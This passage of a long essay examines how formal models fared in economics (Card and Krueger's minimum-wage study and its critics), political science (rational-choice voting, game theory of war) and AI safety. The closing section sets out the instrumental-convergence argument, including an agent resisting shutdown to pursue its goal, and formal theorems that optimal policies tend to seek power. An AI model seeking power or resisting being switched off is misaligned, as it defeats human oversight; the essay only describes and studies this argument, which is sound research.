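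The result changes the explanation of how monetary policy works. In the older model, a rate cut raises consumption almost entirely because the household decides to spend now rather than later. In the new one, this direct effect is small, and most of the increase comes indirectly, because firms hire more workers, who spend their wages. Central bankers using different models could agree that a rate cut raises spending and still disagree about whether it would work in a slump when frightened firms refuse to hire.

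## The minimum wage: when measurement contradicted the standard model

The effects of the minimum wage are easier to study than those of interest rates. A central bank sets one rate for a whole country, so nobody can observe what would have happened with a different one. American states, however, can set their minimum wage above the federal level, so an economist can compare a state that raises it with a neighbour that doesn't. In 1992 two economists made such a comparison, and their result contradicted the standard model of the labour market.

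### What the competitive model predicts

In the competitive model, an employer is too small to influence the going wage. It can hire as many people as it likes at that wage, and nobody will work for less. Suppose a restaurant's first worker brings in 12 an hour, the second 11, the third 10 and so on, because each extra person has less left to do. At a wage of 8 the owner hires five people, since the fifth just covers his pay. If a new law sets the wage at 10, the fourth and fifth workers bring in less than they cost, and the owner lets them go. The model therefore predicts that employment will fall, but not by how much in any actual industry.

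Most economists accepted this prediction. *Appreciating the new economics of the minimum wage*, published by Equitable Growth, cites a late-1940s poll of economists in which 90% of respondents agreed that raising the minimum wage increased unemployment among minimum-wage workers. Econlib (2009) reports that 90% of 211 economists said much the same about young and unskilled workers in 1976, some with provisos, and that the share was still 80% in the early 1990s.

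These economists had evidence as well as theory. Studies of national teenage employment in the 1970s usually found that raising the minimum wage reduced employment, typically by 1–3% for a 10% rise. Richard Lester had compared individual firms around 1960 and often found no loss of employment, but his results seem to have had little effect on what economists told the pollsters.

### Fast food in two states

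On 1 April 1992 New Jersey raised its minimum wage from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour, while Pennsylvania kept its at $4.25. For *Minimum Wages and Employment* (1994), Card and Krueger surveyed 410 Burger King, KFC, Wendy's and Roy Rogers restaurants in New Jersey and eastern Pennsylvania by telephone, a few weeks before the increase and again about eight months after it. They sent an interviewer to the 39 restaurants that did not respond the second time, and counted the six that had closed for good as having no employees. They counted each part-time worker as half a full-time worker.

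| Average workers per restaurant | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| New Jersey | 20.4 | 21.0 | +0.6 |
| Pennsylvania | 23.3 | 21.2 | −2.1 |

Economists call this method difference-in-differences because it takes the gap between the two changes as the effect of the law. Before rounding, the gap was 2.76 workers per restaurant, a relative gain of 13% for New Jersey. The older studies had implied a loss of 0.4 to 1.0 workers.

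Most of the gap comes from the fall in employment in Pennsylvania, so the result depends on whether New Jersey's restaurants would also have lost workers if the law hadn't changed. Card and Krueger checked this by looking at the New Jersey restaurants that already paid $5.00 or more and had little reason to react to the law. These restaurants lost 2.16 workers on average, almost the same as in Pennsylvania.

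The estimate was imprecise. Its standard error implies a 95% range from about 0.1 to 5.4 extra workers, and in some other calculations Card and Krueger could not rule out a small loss. They had good evidence against a large loss but only weak evidence of a gain, although they concluded that the higher minimum wage increased employment.

### A dispute about the data

The first attack was on the telephone survey. Richard Berman of the Employment Policies Institute said that payroll records from 71 restaurants showed a fall in employment, and that economists should use them instead. The Economic Policy Institute (1996), a separate organisation, noted that David Neumark and William Wascher were the only researchers who had been able to see these records.

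Neumark and Wascher then collected more records themselves. Their paper *The Effect of New Jersey's Minimum Wage Increase on Fast-Food Employment* found that, in the combined sample of 230 restaurants, employment in New Jersey fell by 4.6% relative to Pennsylvania. It also found that changes in employment varied three times as much in the telephone data as in the payroll data, which suggests that some managers had given Card and Krueger poor answers.

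Card and Krueger (1998) replied in *A Reanalysis of the Effect of the New Jersey Minimum Wage Increase* with payroll data that employers had reported to the government. In these data, employment grew at a similar rate in both states or slightly faster in New Jersey. They also studied a 1996 federal increase that reversed the states' roles by raising the minimum wage in Pennsylvania but not in New Jersey, and they found no sign that Pennsylvania lost jobs as a result. They traced the different result in the rival sample to a few restaurants owned by the franchisee who had supplied the original Pennsylvania records.

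Neumark and Wascher were right that the telephone data were noisy, but the government data gave little support to their own finding of a loss. In their published reply in 2000, Card and Krueger concluded that the increase had had little or no systematic effect, as quoted in *Krueger and the Minimum Wage*, from the Washington think tank CEPR. They no longer claimed a gain, but their conclusion still contradicted what most economists had believed.

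### Could evidence overturn the model?

Some economists thought that no study of this kind could count for much against the theory. Angus Deaton collected their reactions in *Letter from America* (1996). He was a colleague of Card and Krueger at Princeton and sympathetic to them, but he quotes the critics directly. Finis Welch, a distinguished labour economist, advised, "If you drop an apple and it rises, question your experiment". June O'Neill, the director of the Congressional Budget Office, reminded an audience that theory is also evidence. Thomas Sowell compared the results to cold fusion. Welch ended his review of Card and Krueger's book by recommending that economists not try to collect data.

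James Buchanan, who won the Nobel memorial prize in 1986, put the argument most strongly in the *Wall Street Journal* in April 1996. He called the inverse relationship between price and quantity demanded the core proposition of economics. No self-respecting economist, he wrote, would claim that raising the minimum wage increases employment, just as no physicist would claim that water runs uphill. Anyone who seriously claimed that about the minimum wage was in effect denying that economics had any scientific content. He was glad that only a handful of economists would do so and that the rest had not become "a bevy of camp-following whores".

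AIER, a free-market think tank, points out that the newspaper had asked Buchanan about President Clinton's proposal to raise the federal minimum wage, and that he didn't mention Card and Krueger. It suggests that he was criticizing politicians and officials who overstated the evidence. This fairly corrects the story that he insulted two colleagues, but it matters less to his argument, which would apply to any study that found a gain.

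Cafe Hayek's *Bonus Quotation of the Day* (2013) makes a sensible version of that argument. It says that economists should be open to exceptions to the law of demand, but that the burden of proof is on whoever claims one, particularly when the studies disagree, the labour market is complicated and powerful people would like the exception to be real. On this view, one telephone survey shouldn't persuade anybody to abandon a theory that has worked in many other markets. But an employer can hire more people at a higher wage without violating the law of demand.

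### One employer and six workers

The law of demand describes how buyers respond to a price they cannot influence. A *monopsonist* is an employer with enough power in the labour market to influence the wage. Joan Robinson analysed such employers in 1933 with a model as formal as the competitive one.

Suppose that a town has one employer, and that each worker produces goods worth 10. Some people will work for less than others, so the employer has to offer a higher wage to attract more of them. To hire *L* workers it must pay each of them

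$$w = 4 + L$$

Its profit is what the workers produce minus what it pays them:

$$10L - (4+L)L = 6L - L^2$$

With three workers the wage is 7 and the profit is 9, which is the most the employer can make. A fourth person would work for 8 and produce 10, but the employer would then have to pay the other three 8 as well. The wage bill would rise from 21 to 32, so the fourth worker would cost 11, more than he produces. The employer leaves the job unfilled to keep everyone else's wage down.

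A minimum wage removes this reason for not hiring. If the law requires the employer to pay each worker 9, hiring fewer people can't lower the wage. Five people are willing to work for 9 and each brings in a profit of 1, so the employer hires all five.

| Minimum wage | Workers hired | Wage | Employer's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 7 | 9 |
| 8 | 4 | 8 | 8 |
| 9 | 5 | 9 | 5 |
| 10 | 6 | 10 | 0 |
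| 11 | 0 | – | 0 |

At a wage above 10, every worker costs more than he produces, and the business closes. In the competitive model, by contrast, several employers in the same town would bid the wage up to 10 and employ all six workers without any law. A minimum wage could then only have no effect or destroy jobs.

Buchanan knew that a minimum wage can make a monopsonist hire more people. AIER found that he explained this in a 1954 textbook written with Clark Allen and Marshall Colberg. The three thought a minimum wage was extremely unlikely to raise total employment, because the gap between what workers are paid and what they produce varies from firm to firm, while the law sets one minimum for everyone. Milton Friedman called the monopsony case a "theoretical curiosum".

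The argument about different firms is a good one, as adding a second town to the example shows. This town is identical except that each worker produces only 8, and its employer hires two people at a wage of 6. A minimum wage of 9 adds two jobs in the first town and closes the business in the second, so total employment stays at five. A minimum of 7 doesn't change the first town and adds one job in the second. Whether a minimum wage raises or lowers employment therefore depends on how high it is and how much employers differ, and economists can't learn either of these from the model.

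Economists had thus chosen between two formal models, so a preference for formal models cannot explain their choice. They had modelled monopsony, which the competitive model leaves out, and taught it to undergraduates, but decided it was rare without much measurement. Convenience may have played some part, since the competitive model needs only the going wage, while a monopsony model requires an estimate of how each employer's wage affects the number of people willing to work there. Political views and a justified respect for the law of demand could explain the choice just as well.

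Card and Krueger concluded that neither the competitive model nor the monopsony model explained all their results. If a higher minimum wage makes restaurants hire more people, they should produce more meals and the price should fall. But as the competitive model predicts, meal prices before tax rose in New Jersey relative to Pennsylvania. They rose by about 4%, slightly more than restaurants needed to cover the extra cost. About a quarter of the restaurants had been paying their staff bonuses for finding new recruits, which suggests that they were short of workers. Under monopsony, these restaurants should have added the most workers, but their employment grew no faster than at the others.

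### What later studies found

The New Jersey study covered one law and one industry. Arindrajit Dube, Michael Reich and others extended the method to many more borders, reasoning that neighbouring counties usually have similar economies. Dube, Reich and colleagues describe this work as a bridge between Card and Krueger's case study and the national comparisons that Neumark and Wascher introduced in 1992.

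Cengiz, Dube, Lindner and Zipperer (2019), in *The Effect of Minimum Wages on Low-Wage Jobs*, studied 138 state minimum wage increases. They compared the number of jobs that disappeared below each new minimum with the number that appeared at or just above it. The two were about equal, and the total number of low-wage jobs hardly changed over the next five years. If employers had responded mainly by dismissing people, many more jobs would have disappeared than appeared.

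Economists often report such results as an *own-wage elasticity*, the percentage change in jobs for each 1% by which the minimum wage actually raises pay. At an elasticity of −1, the lost jobs would cancel out the higher pay, so workers as a group would gain nothing. *Minimum Wage Effects and Monopsony Explanations* (2023) gives Cengiz and colleagues' figure for all workers as +0.41. The margin of error easily included zero, so this is better evidence against a large loss of jobs than for a gain. The 2023 paper's own estimate was +0.69.

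Neumark disputes this work too. *Minimum Wage Defenders Proven Wrong?* (2026), published in City Journal by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, describes a new paper in which he and Antonio Rodriguez-Lopez kept Dube's statistical method but changed some of the other choices. City Journal interprets their many estimates as showing that minimum wages reduce employment by about 1% on average, and by slightly more in restaurants.

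Researchers disagree about which jobs to count. Dube and his co-authors looked at jobs paying between $4 below the new minimum and $5 above it, but that range can miss better-paid workers, such as managers, who lose their jobs when a restaurant closes. Researchers also disagree about whether to divide employment by the state's population. Doing so corrects for people leaving for unrelated reasons, but it understates job losses if they are leaving because the minimum wage has made jobs harder to find. Giving every state equal weight also makes the results look worse for the minimum wage, because the populous states of New York and California seem to have lost less employment than other states. According to City Journal, employment may already have been falling in some of these states before they raised the minimum, so the paper won't settle the matter either.

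The most recent test began on 1 April 2024, when California raised the minimum wage from $16 to $20 for fast-food chains with more than 60 locations nationwide, according to the Cato Institute. Fast-food pay in California rose by about 8% relative to the rest of the country.

| Study | Estimated effect on employment |
|---|---|
| Reich, as reported in 2026 | No loss |
| Dube, across 32 calculations | Own-wage elasticity from −0.29 to +0.26 |
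| *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* | A fall of about 3.5% after two years |

Reich used job postings, payroll data and mobile-phone locations, according to Fortune (2026). *Employment Effects of California's Fast Food Minimum Wage* and Dube's *Labor Market Effects of California's $20 Fast-Food Minimum Wage* (2026) used the same two government data sets but reached different results. With an 8% rise in pay, Dube's range corresponds to between 2.3% fewer jobs and 2.1% more. Even the largest estimated job loss in the table implies that the industry's total wage bill rose by about 4%, if hours per worker stayed the same.

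Hours may have changed. In interviews at more than 100 restaurants by a team from the University of California, Santa Cruz, owners and managers described shorter hours, less overtime and more automation (The Washington Times, 2026). Interviews can reveal changes that a count of jobs misses. But without similar interviews in another state, it is hard to know how much of this would have happened anyway, and owners who dislike a law have a reason to blame it.

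The puzzle that Card and Krueger could not solve also appears in the California studies. Dube found that workers became much less likely to leave their jobs, which fits monopsony, since higher pay helps an employer keep staff. But prices also rose. Reich estimated the increase at about 1.5%, while *The Effects of California's $20 Fast Food Minimum Wage on Prices* found 3.3–3.6% for restaurant and takeaway food in general.

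The answers still depend to an uncomfortable degree on who does the research. Neumark found job losses in New Jersey and finds them again in 2026, while Dube and Reich have reported small or no losses throughout. Each may have good reasons for his choices, but hydrologists presumably also think they have good reasons to use the models their institutions have always used. The disagreement has narrowed, though. Economists now mostly argue about whether moderate increases eliminate a few percent of the affected jobs or none.

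### What economists believe now

Economists' views moved slowly. Equitable Growth reports that in 2015 only 26% of a panel of prominent economists agreed that a federal minimum of $15 by 2020 would "substantially" reduce low-wage employment. The word "substantially" makes this statement easier to reject than the older ones. *Consensus among economists 2020* (Geide-Stevenson and La Parra Perez, 2021) is more useful here because it repeated the old question of whether a minimum wage increases unemployment among young and unskilled workers. Its survey of American Economic Association members, with 1,436 usable responses, found only moderate agreement on this question, meaning that the answers met just one of the paper's three tests for consensus.

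Fox News' *Economists warn $30 minimum wage could kill jobs, spike prices* reports on a 2026 survey of more than 160 American economists in which 96% opposed proposals for a minimum above $20. The Employment Policies Institute ran the survey, and Deaton says business groups fund the institute. The result doesn't conflict with the other results, because even economists who firmly believe in monopsony expect a high enough minimum to destroy jobs.

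The old view was therefore wrong as a general rule, or at least held too confidently. New data led economists to correct it, but only after many of them had tried to explain the data away, and the correction is still incomplete about 30 years later.

### From theory to data

Deaton saw the dispute as part of a larger change. Economists suddenly had far more data, and he wrote with approval in 1996 that research had become more empirical and needed less theory. Daniel Hamermesh (2013), in *Six Decades of Top Economics Publishing*, measured the shift toward empirical work by classifying the articles in three leading journals in selected years.

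| Type of article | 1963 | 1983 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | 51% | 58% | 19% |
| Theory with simulation | 2% | 4% | 9% |
| Empirical, using existing data | 39% | 35% | 30% |
| Empirical, using data the authors assembled | 9% | 2% | 34% |
| Experiments | 0% | 1% | 8% |

Angrist, Azoulay, Ellison, Hill and Lu (2017), in *Economic Research Evolves*, used machine learning to classify articles from a much larger set of journals. They found that the shift toward empirical work happened within fields, including those with a strong theoretical tradition, and did not come simply from economists moving into subjects where data are plentiful, such as labour and health. They also found that empirical papers had come to attract more citations than theoretical ones.

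In *Causal Claims in Economics*, Garg and Fetzer (2024) used a language model to extract claims from more than 44,000 working papers. The share of claims supported by a method for causal identification, such as difference-in-differences or a randomised trial, rose from about 4% in 1990 to nearly 28% in 2020.

Given these figures, it is hard to argue that economics today rewards mathematical theory above everything else. But hardness bias may remain, since Akerlof counts causal identification as especially hard. The empirical articles are also mostly statistical, so historians and interviewers have gained much less from the change than economists with large data sets.

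### What a clean comparison leaves out

Some critics object that demanding causal identification narrows research, just as demanding a model once did. Researchers can isolate a cause's effect only if the cause varies between otherwise similar groups, and many important causes don't. Deaton, who had welcomed the new methods in 1996, later became a prominent critic of relying too heavily on randomised trials, partly in joint work with Nancy Cartwright.

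Even the minimum wage, which suits these methods unusually well, shows their limits. Card and Krueger could measure what happened to existing restaurants within eight months. To study effects on restaurant openings, they had to use a rougher comparison of how many branches McDonald's opened in different states. If higher wages gradually lead chains everywhere to buy ordering machines, New Jersey and Pennsylvania change together, and comparing them misses the effect. A federal minimum of $20 would leave no unaffected state to compare against, so economists would have to estimate its effect by extrapolating from smaller increases, which requires a model of how employers behave.

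This bias differs from that of the competitive model, which misled many economists about the overall effect of a minimum wage. A clean eight-month study correctly answers a narrower question, but people often take its answer for the overall effect, as politicians did when they cited Card and Krueger in support of a national increase.

The new methods have also created a problem, which is that published results may be selected for statistical significance. Journals prefer significant results, which usually means estimates at least 1.96 times their standard error. Without selection, results would have no reason to cluster just above that threshold. *Methods Matter* (Brodeur, Cook and Heyes, 2020) examined more than 21,000 tests from 25 leading economics journals and found that they did cluster there, to a degree that varied by method. Either researchers had tried several calculations and reported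 one that was significant, or journals had rejected the ones that were not.

The problem was worst for instrumental variables, a method that uses some outside event to isolate the effect of a cause, followed by difference-in-differences. It was smaller in randomised trials, probably because they leave researchers fewer choices. It was no smaller in the top five journals, and it was not shrinking over time. Card and Krueger's main estimate was 2.03 times its standard error, only just significant. One such result does not prove that the problem affected their paper, and they also reported estimates that were not significant, but readers have some reason to be cautious about the gain they claimed.

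Selective reporting can also protect an old theory. In *Time-Series Minimum-Wage Studies* (1995), Card and Krueger reviewed the studies that had found job losses. If an effect is real and constant, four times as much data should roughly double the ratio of the estimate to its standard error. Later studies had more data, but their ratios tended to be smaller. Card and Krueger suspected that economists had adjusted their calculations until they got the significant loss that theory predicted, and that journals had preferred to publish such results. Alternatively, the effect may have weakened over time. If their suspicion was right, economists' trust in the competitive model had biased the evidence as well as its interpretation.

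For the same reason, counting studies is a poor way to settle the question. The Cato Institute cites a review by Neumark and Peter Shirley in which 79.3% of American studies since 1992 found a negative effect on employment. That figure reflects what economists chose to publish, and it gives a tiny loss the same weight as a large one.

To try to limit selective reporting, Clemens and Strain published their analysis plan in 2017 and applied it to each new year of data, with minor changes requested by referees. After adding the final data, from 2019, they found that relatively large minimum wage increases had reduced employment among people with little experience and education by just over 2.5 percentage points. Their estimates for small increases varied around zero. Together, these results are what one might expect if employers have some power over wages and the law can push pay beyond what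 some of them can afford. They fit neither the rule that every increase destroys jobs nor the claim that none does.

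## Political science: the rational-choice model of voting

In its simplest form, the rational-choice model of voting implies that hardly anybody should vote in a large election, yet millions of people do. This problem is easy to see, whereas economists could argue about the minimum wage for decades because lost jobs are hard to count.

The model belongs to rational choice theory, which explains political outcomes as the result of individual choices. Its users assume that people rank possible outcomes consistently, so that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C, and that they choose the action with the highest expected benefit. Anthony Downs applied the theory to elections in *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957), and William Riker did more than anyone to establish it in political science. According to the National Academies memoir *William Harrison Riker*, he took up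 game theory and related methods in the mid-1950s and spent the rest of his career using them to build a science of politics.

### A tenth of a cent

Riker and Ordeshook (1968), in *A Theory of the Calculus of Voting*, began with an awkward result. Earlier theorists had set out to explain political behaviour as rational choice and had ended up concluding that voting, the most basic political act, was irrational. The standard equation for the reward from voting is

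$$R = pB - C + D$$

where *p* is the chance that one vote decides the election, *B* is how much the voter gains if the preferred candidate wins, *C* is the cost of voting in time and trouble, and *D* is the satisfaction of doing one's civic duty. A person votes if *R* is above zero.

Suppose *p* is one in ten million, *B* is \$10,000 and *C* is \$5. The expected gain *pB* is then a tenth of a cent. Without *D*, the reward is −\$4.999, so the voter should stay at home. Voting would be worthwhile only if *B* were above \$50 million or *p* were above one in 2,000.

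The chance of deciding an election also depends on how many other people vote. Suppose for simplicity that it is one divided by the number of voters. If ten million people start out intending to vote, they will drop out until only about 2,000 are left, at which point voting is just worth the effort. The model therefore predicts a tiny turnout rather than none. Law & Liberty defends the model with a similar distinction, arguing that a model which needs additions to reach normal turnout is not the same as one which predicts zero. This is correct, but 2,000 voters out of ten million is still far below normal turnout.

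### A term that can fit any result

Donald Green and Ian Shapiro made turnout one of their main cases in *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994). They argued that rational choice theorists revised their theories after seeing the evidence, picked problems to suit the method, and selected evidence that agreed with their theories. Angolano quotes their verdict that many of the theory's conjectures had never been tested, and that the existing tests either failed or supported "banal" claims. Johnson (1996), who found a "kernel of truth" in the charges, notes that Green and Shapiro chose areas where the theory had the best reputation, such as turnout and legislative politics.

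The duty term is a clear example of patching. The voter in the example votes if *D* is above \$4.999 and abstains if it is below. But if researchers infer *D* from whether she voted, the equation fits either outcome. Adding *D* also leaves *pB* with almost no effect on the result. The remaining claim, that people vote when their wish to do so outweighs the bother, is obvious without a model.

Ordeshook (2006) recalled in a retrospective that he and Riker had set out to show that people respond logically to how close an election is, not to defend a duty term, *D*. He admitted that their data on closeness were weak. He also wrote that adding *D* raised the question of whether they had made voting rational only by turning rationality into a tautology.

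A theorist can escape the tautology by measuring *D* separately. Survey researchers wrote about civic duty in the early 1950s, before Downs published his book, so the idea did not come from the model. But their surveys couldn't show that duty makes people vote. Someone who votes out of habit may tell an interviewer that voting is a duty, and people also exaggerate how often they have voted.

### What the model predicts at the margin

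Defenders replied that the model was meant to predict changes in turnout at the margin, not its overall level. More people should vote when an election is close or when voting gets easier. If models should be judged by their predictions, as Friedman argued, this one could be useful for predicting such changes even if it is wrong about why anybody votes. Sanders, reviewing the tests, reports that the equation had shown some predictive value with various modifications, but no two studies had measured its terms in the same way, so it is hard to say which version had succeeded.

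This defence works much better for costs than for closeness. If a new polling station cuts the cost of voting from \$5 to \$4, the reward rises by a dollar. If a tight race doubles *p* to one in five million, the reward rises by a tenth of a cent, which would sway only people who were almost exactly undecided about voting. When turnout does rise in close elections, it is more likely because campaigns work harder or because voters greatly overestimate their chance of deciding the result.

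*pB* can exceed the cost of voting if we drop the assumption that voters are selfish. Suppose a voter thinks her candidate would be worth \$100 to each of ten million other people. Even if she gives their gains only a tenth of the weight she gives her own, *B* rises by \$100 million and *pB* by \$10, twice the cost of voting. This change is less ad hoc than adding *D*, because it still implies that turnout should fall when *p* does. It also shows that the original result depended heavily on assuming selfishness, which rational choice theory doesn't require.

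Defenders also said that the critics had no better theory to offer. In *Sorting Through the Wealth of Notions*, a defence of formal work on war, Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow state the principle behind this reply, which is that a theory is falsified when an alternative fits the range of predictions better. The lack of a better theory is a good reason to keep working on a flawed one, but it does little to show that the flawed theory is true. And there was an alternative explanation for the level of turnout, civic duty, which the modellers had borrowed for their own equation.

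### Letters to 80,000 households

Green later helped to make the duty term, *D*, more specific. In *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008) divided it into the private satisfaction people get from doing their duty and the pride or shame they feel when others know whether they voted. The second part depends on how likely others are to find out, which a researcher can change by sending people a letter.

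Gerber and colleagues ran their experiment before Michigan's primary election of August 2006, which had few important contests, so *pB* was even closer to zero than usual. They selected 180,002 households from the official list of voters. Eleven days before the vote, they sent each of four letters to about 20,000 randomly chosen households, and sent nothing to the other 99,999. All four letters urged people to do their civic duty. After the election, the researchers used public records to check who had voted.

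| What the letter added | Turnout | Gain over no letter (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| No letter | 29.7% | – |
| Only a reminder to vote | 31.5% | 1.8 |
| A notice that researchers would check whether people voted | 32.2% | 2.5 |
| A list of who in the household had voted in 2004, with a promise to send an updated one | 34.5% | 4.8 |
| The same list and promise, covering the neighbours as well | 37.8% | 8.1 |

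The letter about the neighbours raised turnout more than live phone calls had in earlier experiments, and about as much as canvassers at the door. Reforms that make voting easier, such as registration on election day, are thought to raise turnout by three percentage points or less.

The result could easily have been the opposite. In one earlier study, telling people not to litter had made them litter more, and heavy-handed letters might have annoyed people into staying at home. The equation could not settle this in advance, because Gerber and colleagues had included a term for how publicity might strengthen or weaken a private sense of duty without specifying its sign. The term turned out to be about zero, since regular and occasional voters responded in much the same way. The mathematics helped them separate two motives that had been lumped together as "duty", but they needed the experiment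 to find out how either one works.

Gerber and colleagues tested the letters only on people who had voted in the 2004 general election, and they couldn't say whether the letters would work as well in a presidential race. J-PAL's summary of the study, *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, says that the effect later faded, perhaps partly because interest in the presidential contest overshadowed it. Because the experiment measured only changes in turnout, it also doesn't explain why 29.7% of the people who got no letter voted in a primary with so little at stake.

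### "Rigor or Rigor Mortis?"

The dispute moved to the study of war when Walt (1999), in *Rigor or Rigor Mortis?*, reviewed recent work in security studies that used game theory, the mathematics of decisions whose results depend on what others decide. He asked whether this work was logically consistent, original and true. He rated it highly for consistency but argued that it had produced few new ideas. One elaborate model of crises, for example, implies that states don't start a crisis when they think the other side has a big advantage. He also argued that modellers seldom tested their ideas.

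Walt's most telling example is *The Balance of Power* (1989), by Emerson Niou, Peter Ordeshook and Gregory Rose. In their model, a state in danger can save itself by giving resources to the strongest state until that state holds exactly half of all resources. Suppose three states hold 40, 35 and 25 units, and the first two could join forces to destroy the third. The third gives 10 units to the first, so the three now hold 50, 35 and 15. The second state now has to protect the third, because if the first gained any more, it could absorb them both.

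Rational states in this model never fight, since they can always bargain instead. Niou, Ordeshook and Rose therefore had to explain the First World War by factors outside the model, describing it as in effect a preventive war by Russia against a rising Germany. Walt replied that they had no evidence Russian leaders saw it that way, and that plenty of evidence pointed to Germany as the driving force. He also pointed out that real states rarely hand over resources on such a scale.

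Another of his examples resembles the selective use of evidence that Green and Shapiro had criticized. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and David Lalman argued in *War and Reason* (1992) that a democracy may attack a non-democracy first because it fears that its own reluctance to fight will be exploited. They illustrated this with Turkey, which invaded Cyprus in 1974 but had held back in 1967. Greece was under military rule in both crises. To fit the 1967 crisis to the theory, they wrote that the Greek dictatorship faced constraints more typical of a democracy.

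Several modellers replied in the same journal. Powell, in *The Modeling Enterprise and Security Studies*, compared formal models to accounting standards, which let outsiders see what a firm is doing. He took an example from Walt's article, which had said that the cost of fighting in one of Powell's models was essentially the same as the "offense-defense balance". Powell showed that the two differ under one natural definition of the balance, the advantage of attacking over being attacked. Suppose a state wins with probability 0.6 if it attacks and 0.4 if it is attacked, victory is worth 1, and fighting costs 0.1 either way. Attacking is then worth 0.5 and being attacked 0.3. If the cost of fighting rises to 0.3, these values fall to 0.3 and 0.1. War is less attractive, but the advantage of attacking is still 0.2. Powell granted that Walt might have had another definition in mind, but complained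 that nobody could tell without a clear statement.

Bueno de Mesquita and Morrow argued that logical consistency has to come before Walt's other two tests, because any conclusion follows from a self-contradictory theory, so no evidence can count against it. They cited a surprising result they had published with a co-author, which turned out to rest on a mathematical error. Readers could find the error because the paper stated every assumption. They also cited work by Powell on a famous argument about nuclear war, in which each side strikes because it fears the other is about to. Powell showed that the argument depends on an unstated assumption that the sides cannot end the crisis by giving in. If either side can, nuclear war can start only by accident.

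Zagare (1999), in *All Mortis, No Rigor*, called formal models the best protection against bad arguments. The Wilson Quarterly's *A New Science of Politics?* quotes Niou and Ordeshook describing political science as "mired in imprecision, vagueness, obscure logic, ill-defined constructs". In *The Contributions of Rational Choice*, Martin described herself as a consumer rather than a producer of rational-choice theory, and valued it for connecting propositions that other scholars had left separate.

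These replies are a stronger defence of the logic of formal work than of its record of testing. Walt had counted the articles that contained a formal model in four leading journals from 1989 to 1998.

| Journal | Articles with a formal model | Of these, with systematic evidence |
|---|---|---|
| *World Politics* | 12 | 5 |
| *Journal of Conflict Resolution* | 37 | 13 |
| *International Studies Quarterly* | 26 | 10 |
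| *International Organization* | 14 | 7 |
| Total | 89 | 35 (39%) |

Walt concluded that testing was not a central part of formal theory. Powell concluded the opposite from the same 39%, and added that some of the most admired non-formal works had no systematic tests either. Neither gave the share of *non-formal* articles that tested their claims, so it is hard to say whether 39% is low. Powell wrote that Walt had compared the two approaches without systematic evidence, that he himself had picked his examples to counter Walt's points, and that no social scientist would take either assessment seriously on that basis.

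### The Perestroika protest

In October 2000 an anonymous email signed "Mr. Perestroika" began to circulate among American political scientists. Its author attacked the leadership of the American Political Science Association and its main journal, the *American Political Science Review*, for favouring a narrow kind of technical work. Many scholars took up the complaint and extended it to hiring and graduate training. They objected to statistics as well as formal models, so their protest was closer to Akerlof's charge of hardness bias than to a complaint about modelling alone.

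The protesters could point to a large amount of rational choice work in the *Review*, but estimates of its share varied. Walt collected three: nearly 40% of articles according to Green and Shapiro, 22% between 1980 and 1993 according to another scholar, and 15–20% according to the journal's editor. They presumably differ because some count every article that assumes rational actors and others count only those with a worked-out model. Rational choice articles were a minority in all three estimates. The estimates date from the 1990s, so they don't show whether the share has since changed.

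In 2003 the association launched a second journal, *Perspectives on Politics*, for a wider range of work. When scholars discussed the protest in a later symposium, nobody opposed pluralism, not even contributors from the camp accused of dominating the discipline. Similarly, Andre and Falk found that most economists privately favoured more variety than they thought their colleagues did. But even a department that supports pluralism has to choose between approaches when it has only one post to fill.

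### Wrong conclusions or misdirected effort?

Official results contradicted the simple model at every election, so political scientists never came to believe that people don't vote. The model's own users called the contradiction a paradox and tried to resolve it. Economists, by contrast, could hold on to a mistaken rule about the minimum wage because the evidence was noisy.

There is a better case that researchers put their effort in the wrong place. Apart from their own pilot studies, Gerber and colleagues knew of no experiments on social pressure and voting since the 1920s, when Harold Gosnell sent people mail that derided non-voters as "slackers". For much of that time, theorists debated how a rational person could vote at all. But formal modelling can't be the only cause, because survey researchers, who had no attachment to the equation, didn't run such experiments either.

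In security studies, a preference for models could distort beliefs more easily, because wars are rare and nobody can experiment on them. The claim about Russia in 1914 is probably an error of this kind, but it came from one book, and historical evidence against it was already available. Walt thought the larger effect was on the choice of subject. Modellers concentrated on crises between two states, which are mathematically tractable, and on his account joined the debates about ethnic conflict and the end of the Cold War only after others had shaped them. Powell disputed this and listed formal work on several of these subjects. Even if Walt was right, other people in the field were studying what the modellers left out, so the field did not have to assume that something had no effect because nobody had modelled it.

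*Revolution or Contribution?*, a review of research on Latin America, reaches a similarly moderate conclusion. It finds that rational choice work neither forced a major rethinking of established theories nor filled major gaps, though it clarified some things that scholars had only partly understood, and it worked best on narrow questions. The main drawback of political scientists' interest in formal models therefore seems to be that it took time, journal space and jobs away from other work. Counts of published articles understate this loss because they leave out the regional specialists and historians whom departments did not hire.

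## AI safety: theorems about power-seeking

People who study the dangers of advanced AI have even fewer cases to learn from than people who study wars, because the systems they worry about most don't exist yet. They first made one of their main arguments in words, and later gave it a mathematical proof. Philosophers have since disputed what the proof shows, and its lead author now has serious reservations of his own.

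The argument concerns AI agents, systems that choose actions in pursuit of a goal. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more money, computing power or information, and an agent can't achieve much once someone has switched it off. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee therefore has a reason to stop people from switching it off. Steve Omohundro made this argument in 2008, and Nick Bostrom developed it in 2012. It is usually called instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means.

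Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) argues that power is useful for pursuing objectives, so a system with a problematic objective will have an incentive to seek it. Carlsmith distinguishes this from the argument that AI systems will seek power because humans do. He also considers the reply that training AI systems not to seek power may not be very hard, since evolution was not aimed at preventing power-seeking in humans.

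Other researchers, including Yann LeCun and Anthony Zador, suspected that the worry came from imagining machines as people. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to clarify the dispute with a model that contains no human-like instincts. They published it in 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

### Power as an average

The model is a Markov decision process, a standard description of choice over time. It has a finite set of states, some actions available in each state, and a probability that each action leads to each possible next state. A *reward function* gives every state a number. A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in each state, and an *optimal policy* collects as much reward as possible over time. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent looks only one step ahead when γ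 is near 0 and becomes more patient as γ approaches 1.

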